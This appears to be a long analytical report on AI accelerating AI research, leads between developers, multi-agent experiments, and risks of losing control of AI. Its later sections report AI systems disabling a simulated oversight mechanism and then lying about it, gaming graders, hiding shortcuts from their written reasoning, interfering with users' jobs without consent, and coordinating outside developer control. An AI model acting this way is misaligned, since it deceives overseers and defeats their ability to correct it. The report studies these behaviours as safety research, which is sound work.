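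The study also shows how much can depend on wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

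### Whether AI caused the speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running page of comments, offers another explanation for the change in pace. In a comment added after METR published its study, the writer noted that OpenAI's scores also started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

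This would explain why the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It also fits METR's view that AI wasn't the main cause at first. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is the main cause now, but that judgement rests on evidence the public can't see. Both accounts could be partly right, if reasoning models raised the pace in 2025 and AI assistance has kept it from falling back.

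A one-off jump could also distort the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the scores well. The graph has few points and wide error bars, so this mainly shows that more than one trend could fit the data.

Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. In METR's own 2025 trial, programmers had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

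### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A 12-fold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, explained how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026). She works backwards from the twofold gain in three steps.

Estimating how much software progress has sped up requires separating it from the effect of training compute. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some measure of capability, 5 from better software and 5 from larger training runs. If they now gain 20 and training compute is growing no faster than before, software must supply 15 points, three times the old rate. If software had supplied 8 of the original 10 points, as Kaplan's account makes plausible, it would now have to supply 18, or 2.25 times the old rate. Cotra uses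 a range of two to three times.

The second step accounts for the computing that experiments need. If labour and computing matter equally and computing hasn't grown any faster, output grows only with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra then raises the estimate because ideas get harder to find and researchers have been using them up faster for months. The result is equivalent to about ten times the labour, with a wide margin in both directions. Cotra compares this to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

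The starting figure makes a big difference. If Anthropic's pace had increased by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, a company whose progress came equally from software and compute would need nine points a year from software, up from five. That 1.8-fold rise would take about 3.2 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra thinks ten is surprisingly close to the staff's estimate of 12, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence.

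Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, meaning that better models speed up researchers, who then build still better models sooner. In the feedback model, this happens only if the gains more than offset both the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the shortage of computing for experiments. Neither a twofold gain in pace nor a tenfold gain in labour proves that they will.

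Cost may also limit the speedup. dprkay cites OpenAI figures suggesting that the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were each using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, a few more doublings would make each researcher extremely expensive.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to take 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9:

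1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

Dividing the growth multiplicatively gives almost the same answer, since 1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67. The first method would give only 1.32 with the 1.4-fold figure for all developers.

The result didn't fit the group's model. Kokotajlo expected faster progress than the others, but even his version of the August forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. By Cotra's method, a 1.7-fold gain implies nearly six times the labour if software and compute previously contributed equally. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had estimated a twofold gain in programming. Programming is only part of research, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give a rough idea of how large the surprise was. The group considered whether the inputs or the model's structure were wrong, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

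Others had made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thought people should have expected a larger speed-up, because six weeks before METR's study Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

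In the AI Futures Project's 10 November update, every contributor forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down much. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September.

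The group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
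| Davidson's simple model, if a software-only singularity happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods depend on evidence from one company's staff and benchmarks over one year. If Anthropic's recent pace is a delayed benefit from reasoning models, several of the dates would move later. The last method also relies on model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, which the group's model had treated as very unlikely. Those runs are therefore unusual, and they come from a model that had just made a large forecasting error. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later. The staff estimates give the latest date in the table, although the group worries that such estimates are too optimistic.

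Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, has also become more worried. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this is much less likely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Patel summarised this as about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's 20% would be about 7% a year if spread evenly over three years, compared with Christiano's 33% for the first year alone. Erdil's median date for full automation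 is 2040.

Erdil doubts whether the loop can run through many orders of magnitude on roughly fixed chips and data before it fizzles out, though he doesn't deny that AI is speeding up research. In the feedback model's terms, he is unsure that r is high enough, and stays high enough, to overcome the shortage of experiments. The public part of METR's study has little bearing on that, because it covers a period when people still directed the research and computing was still growing. His position is therefore easier to defend than the recent figures might suggest. Those figures do make the shorter forecasts harder to dismiss, since a company where AI has already doubled the pace is much closer to testing the loop than most forecasters expected for 2026.

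*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data OpenAI and Google have published on their AI's real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. These results are evidence against the idea that AI will soon run whole research projects by itself, but they don't contradict METR, because AI can still speed up research by doing many short tasks.

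### What measurements would decide

The simplest test is to keep tracking how fast Anthropic's scores rise. If AI's contribution compounds, they should soon grow at three or four times the old rate. If the company was catching up on reasoning models, growth should stay near twice the old rate or fall back. Other developers' scores would also help, because a speed-up caused by AI assistance should appear wherever researchers have similarly good AI. The benchmarks may make this test unreliable, since METR warns that Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on more of them. Kinniment and colleagues also find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

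Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. If loss starts to fall faster, better reinforcement learning can't fully explain faster progress. If it doesn't, AI could still be speeding up research on reinforcement learning.

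A company could test whether experiments are the bottleneck by giving some research teams more AI agents and others more computing, then comparing what they discover. If extra agents help little without extra computing, Erdil's doubts would look much better supported. Repeating the comparison as models improve would show whether better software makes experiments need less computing.

Companies could also publish how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing. The last would help in estimating r, but Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing between capabilities and safety midway through METR's study, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic now says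 it will let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. If they can also see the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted, they could work out a range for r without publishing the methods behind it.

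## The evidence on one powerful agent or many

A company whose AI speeds up its research could pull away from its competitors. Whether that would leave one powerful agent or many depends on how far ahead the company already is and whether copies of its AI would act together. Researchers have measured how far apart developers are in some detail, but they have only begun to study how groups of AI agents behave.

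### How far apart the developers are

The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are almost level. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its index of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Google's best model scored 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model. Moonshot released the model's weights a week later.

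Three days before those scores came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro led GPT-6 Astra on the index's previous version, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Artificial Analysis then replaced several tests, and most of the index now uses private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train on. The change widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models*, which compares models on 17 tests, also found that open models lag further on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months), so public tests probably understate how far behind they are.

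Because points are hard to interpret, several groups measure the gap in time. They look up when the best closed models first reached the score that a follower has now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects such figures, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) adds some from December. Two government bodies have made their own measurements: CAISI, which tests AI for the US government, and Britain's AI Security Institute, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

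| Measured by | Date | Follower | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, overall | About 3 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, overall | 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
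| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | About 3 (93 days) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, overall | About 6 (177 days) |

There is no clear trend in the gap between leaders and followers. In UK AISI's tests, the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed, while Epoch AI's measure of the overall gap grew slightly.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are also a rough guide to the American lead over China. Epoch AI compared the two countries' models directly, up to about the end of 2025, and found Chinese models seven months behind on average, with a gap of between 4 and 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report nevertheless called the gap "effectively closed". Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). But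 a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. In May the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which was 5% of the leading score but four months of progress. By the same conversion, the best public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about a month and a half of one another, and their margins of error overlapped.

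An overall score can also hide differences in the skills that would matter most in a conflict. In May Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important tests, as Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But it did much worse at hacking in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, so the gap may be smaller for criminals than it was in the test.

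All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If a company's best private model were six months ahead of its best public one, its lead would be much larger than outsiders could tell.

### What narrows a lead and what widens it

Followers catch up partly by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, and some used several times less computing power. Even when a company publishes no details, its release shows rivals that such a system can be built. Methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change employers.

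Leaders benefit from these channels too. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, so researchers often move to the leaders. Copying also takes time. A rival that learned every secret of a new model on its release day might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working during those months.

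Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Observers disagree about how much it helped Moonshot. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that it contributed little and that Moonshot did well by scaling up known methods. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the model's weak hacking results as support for the accusation. Those results don't settle whether Moonshot used distillation. A model trained on the answers of one that refused to help with hacking would be weak at it, but so would a model whose developer had simply put less effort into hacking.

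Theft would close a gap faster than any of these. A spy who copied a model's trained parameters, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*, would get all its abilities at once. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and train its successor, so the leader might soon be ahead again.

Computing power widens a lead more than anything else. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. American export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips, although some smuggle them or rent computing power abroad. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) carries a report that American limits could lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

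Secrecy widens a lead because nobody can distil a model that its developer doesn't release. A leader can also pull further ahead by using AI for its own research, especially if it has more chips to run that AI on. In April Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet major. Seven months later METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the effect could soon matter a great deal.

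### How a six-month lead could become five years

A rival that is six months behind has reached the point where the leader was six months ago. How long it needs to reach the leader's present position depends on how fast it moves from now on. If we count progress in months of work at today's pace, then

final gap = starting gap + (leader's speed − rival's speed) × time.

At equal speeds the gap stays at six months. If the leader alone runs ten times faster for six months, it makes 60 months of progress while the rival makes six, and the gap becomes

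6 + (10 − 1) × 6 = 60 months.

| What happens during the six months | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep today's pace | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Leader doubles its pace | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Leader runs ten times faster | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| The same, but the rival copies half of the leader's extra progress | 60 | 33 | 33 |
| Both run ten times faster | 60 | 60 | 6 |

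The second row is closest to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Cotra's figure of ten was for research labour, and a tenfold increase in labour raises the pace of progress by much less than tenfold. Nobody has shown that a tenfold pace is possible, or that a company could keep it up for six months.

The rival might not need 60 months to catch up. If it also began running ten times faster at the end of the six months, it would take another six months to reach the point the leader had reached by then. It would be six months behind on the calendar, as it was at the start. In the last row, the rival would need only 18 days to cover the remaining gap. A large lead in progress may therefore be brief, and its importance depends on what the leader can do in that time.

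### Whether five years of progress would be decisive

Sixty months is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2026, so a 60-month gap in AI would be enormous. It still might not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, because a weaker state doesn't need equally good technology to deter an attack.

Nuclear deterrence is a good test. Suppose a state could fire 200 warheads after an attack, and the leader's AI has designed defences that stop each one with 99% reliability. The chance that at least one gets through is

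1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

To bring that chance below 5%, the defences could let through no more than about one warhead in 3,900. The leader would also have to trust defences it had never used in a real war.

A company that makes five years of software progress in six months has still had only six months to build interceptors, sensors and launch sites. AI could speed up construction, but it would have to speed up work in mines, factories and shipyards as well as in the laboratory.

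The calculation assumes that the defences succeed or fail against each warhead separately. A leader that could disable the rival's command system, or locate all its submarines, might stop every warhead at once. Hacking is therefore a more plausible route to dominance than better interceptors, so gaps in hacking ability are especially important. The rival can make hacking harder with old technology, for example by keeping its launch systems off computer networks. But it might not discover a weakness until the leader exploited it.

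Deterrence also protects only some of the leader's rivals, since competing companies and countries such as Brazil have no nuclear weapons. Even a state that can't be conquered can lose influence if the leader's economy grows a hundred times larger than its own. Nuclear weapons would make sudden conquest less likely, but they wouldn't stop one country or company from gradually becoming dominant.

### When copies would act as one

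Even if one company gets far ahead, its AI may consist of millions of running copies. They share trained parameters, so they have the same skills and blind spots. If training has given the model lasting goals, every copy starts out with those too.

Shared errors can make a group of copies do worse than a more varied group. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In some groups every agent saw the same random number, and in others each saw a different one. Across all the groups, the numbers were the same and the agents chose each service about equally often, yet the groups that saw different numbers used the capacity better. Agents that think alike and see the same thing tend to make the same choice, just as drivers who hear the same traffic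 report may all take the same side road.

Identical copies of an AI can have conflicting goals. When a chess program plays against itself, each copy tries to beat the other. Copies agree if their goal is about the world, such as preserving a particular forest, but they may conflict if it refers to themselves or their users. Two copies that each have the goal of staying running will compete for the last available computer, and two that serve rival companies will bargain against each other. Copies also become less alike as they gain different memories or go through further training.

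Copies of an AI may find it easier to keep a secret agreement, because each can predict what another will do by considering what it would do in the same position. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents coordinated with one another without being asked to.

### Experiments with groups of agents

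Two studies from late 2026 tested how well copies of an AI work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave copies a common task, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. It followed up *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

In one task, the AI wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least

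(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the AI had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers, all using the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most set-ups about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the others. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points. A model's general ability therefore didn't predict how its copies would behave in a team.

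The transcripts suggest that the teams did worse because programmers in a team were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a problem they noticed outside their own part. These habits accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task. Letting the agents chat or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety for the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

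These copies had the same training and the same instructions about the overall goal, but they didn't behave like one agent, because each kept to its own assignment. That is evidence against assuming a company's copies will automatically act together. But this tendency offers little protection against a unified AI, because one appointment and one document were usually enough to bring the team close to a single agent's behaviour. The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model classified the behaviour in the transcripts.

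*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. In its 77 scenarios, people shared something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. The study tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

The teams did worse in all four settings. In the computing task, between four and 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their shared budget allowed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but 10% did in teams of 16.

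Some agents worked against each other. Agents using OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities. In the group bookings, Claude agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the runs.

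More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents found places for 81% of urgent patients when they could share only notes and the calendar, but only 69.5% when they could also message one another. Clearer instructions made more difference, raising the messaging team's rate to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent.

So copies of one model can conflict when they serve different people, but these conflicts were fairly mild. The agents were booking appointments and running jobs, and none had a chance to gain lasting power. Paliskara and colleagues also chose scenarios in which people's wishes clashed. They used AI judges to identify interference and unsupported claims, and didn't check the results against human judgements. They cite research by Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals escalated a dispute into a turf war, so conflicts between copies can become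 more serious.

### What to count

Open-weight models make it even harder to say how many agents there are. If a thousand hospitals, banks and ministries run Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own computers, they are all using copies of one model. Low prices encourage this spread. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hidden goal or serious flaw in the original model could affect all its owners, including rivals who thought they were independent, so power might be less widely shared than the number of owners would normally suggest. The developer couldn't recall the copies, although owners could retrain theirs, which would make them less alike.

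The experiments don't show what more capable copies would do over months or years with their own memories and resources. Outsiders also can't tell how far ahead a company's private models are, or whether a faster research loop would keep widening the gap.

Arbel and colleagues suggested counting each unit with stable, coherent goals as one agent, but an agent's goals may depend on its instructions. The sepsis programmers acted more like one agent after one of them took charge of safety. Researchers could test more directly whether copies act as one agent by giving a copy the chance to help another copy against its own user's interests. If copies usually took that chance, even when they worked for rival companies, counting them as one agent in a conflict would make sense. If they stayed loyal to their users, the number of owners would be a better guide to how many agents hold power.

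## Whether people can keep control, and which people

Suppose a tax office uses AI to choose which returns to audit. The AI might skip difficult cases because it scores better for finishing quickly, which would mean the tax office doesn't fully control it. Or it might do exactly what officials ask, and they might ask it to audit the president's opponents. Better engineering could stop the AI from skipping cases, but it would also make the political audits easier, because officials could rely on the AI to carry them out.

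Whether AI systems will do as directed is a separate question from who directs them. Researchers can at least partly test whether a model follows instructions, but who gives those instructions depends on law, money and politics.

### Carlsmith's six premises

People who fear losing control of AI often give a single probability, which hides where they disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split the danger into six premises and estimated the chance that each would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

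| Premise | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
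| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is therefore about 5%. Like MIRI's case, the argument relies on the idea that power helps with almost any long-term goal. But it doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff or a single winner, because the fifth premise concerns the combined effect of all power-seeking systems.

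Carlsmith doubted the third and fifth premises most. He thought training might remove most of the power-seeking that developers can observe, and that a system would fool its testers only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far less than it would take to end human power. By one estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, yet people stayed in charge. Disasters also provoke a response, as when nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power.

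In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Faster progress in AI alone could justify most of that rise. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other figures gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%. If powerful AI arrives decades before 2070, developers will have less time to make it safe, which is a reason to raise the other figures too.

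Multiplying the premises' probabilities has weaknesses, several of which Carlsmith discusses himself. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier premises have come true, which is hard to imagine fully. If AI had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, people's attempts to stop it would have been failing, so worse damage may be more likely than it seems now. Raising the fourth and fifth estimates to 80% and 60% would bring the original total to 9.5%. People also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so a longer list tends to give a lower total. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%.

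To check for this, Carlsmith redid the estimate with three premises and again got about 5% (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2). This check is weak because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent. He also points out that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, somebody might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

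As with the ending of *AI 2027*, the total is very sensitive to small disagreements about each step. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The list is more useful for locating a disagreement than for estimating the total. To reach MIRI's 90% estimate for extinction, someone would have to assign more than 90% to both of the premises that Carlsmith put at 40%.

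### Whether control is impossible

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can never fully control advanced AI. It describes four ways a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- **Explicit control:** It stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit control:** It stops at the first safe place.
- **Aligned control:** It guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
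- **Delegated control:** It doesn't wait for an order. It has already stopped at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Further down the list, the car needs less guidance and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety. If they keep control, they may give dangerous or contradictory orders, and if AI makes the decisions, they aren't in control. He thinks they can get "safer" AI at best, which he considers inadequate when human survival is at stake.

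This conclusion depends on a very strict standard. Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control a simple noughts-and-crosses program. His dilemma isn't unique to AI, since anyone who hires a surgeon gives up some control in return for skill. In one proof he quotes, nobody can keep *every* advanced AI under control, because even if one developer builds a provably safe system, another can build and release an unsafe one. That problem comes from what people do, and laws might reduce it.

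Imperfect control may be enough. Carlsmith distinguishes between a fully aligned system, which would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation, and a practically aligned one, which doesn't do so in the situations it meets. He expects full alignment to be very difficult but is much less sure that practical alignment will be, because people can also limit what a system can do and where they use it.

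Practical safety has to last, however. A 1% chance of losing control each year adds up to about 63% over a century. If people learn from their mistakes and halve the yearly chance every ten years, the total never gets above about 18%. The long-run risk therefore depends mainly on whether safety improves faster than AI becomes more dangerous, which an impossibility proof can't settle.

Even Yudkowsky, in remarks that Yampolskiy quotes, said he would feel very relaxed about solving the problem if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failing. He is pessimistic because he thinks humanity has too little time and too few attempts. Christiano argued that early failures are weak evidence of impossibility, because people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove that it has no solution.

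### Evidence from current systems

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: AI must be able to undermine people's control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. An agent that can rent computers and run code on them has far more opportunity than a customer-service chatbot.

In February 2026 they judged that AI systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. In one laboratory test, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs," and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. But when models did such things, they typically failed in basic ways or testers caught them, and agents couldn't work independently for long.

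The judgement about long tasks was soon out of date, because by November AI could finish tasks that take a person a week. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents did act together outside their developer's control. But this wasn't a loss of control in the usual sense, because regaining control was possible and, as far as anyone knows, not extremely costly.

A model's tendencies are harder to measure than its capabilities, because a model can behave well for different reasons. During training, an automated grader scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to do what they intend will behave the same as one that tries to get a high score.

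*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

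| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. It also followed the grader's supposed preferences about coding style more than the early version did, on average across 14 evaluations. Learning to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 points on average, and by 86 in a copy that had learned to cheat on tests.

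These results come from unfinished versions of a model that is now old, and the trend varied between evaluations. Pleasing a grader is also very different from seeking power. Still, the study weakens two common reasons for confidence. High scores on safety tests can't show which kind of model developers have. More varied training may not help either, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward gets full marks, leaving the training nothing to correct.

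Penalties can also make bad behaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would therefore have overstated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

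Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. That is a good result, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so the result is weaker evidence of how Argon would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of their November interview. He expects better graders to help with the next few generations of models, and hopes that AI will find a fuller solution after that. Combining approaches could improve the odds. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%, but it would still be 40% if they all failed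 for the same reason, such as models recognising tests.

Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within the year at one in three. If only a superintelligence could take over, that chance and the full-speed estimate together imply that a superintelligence built within the year would take over more than 30% of the time.

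### What good behaviour today is worth

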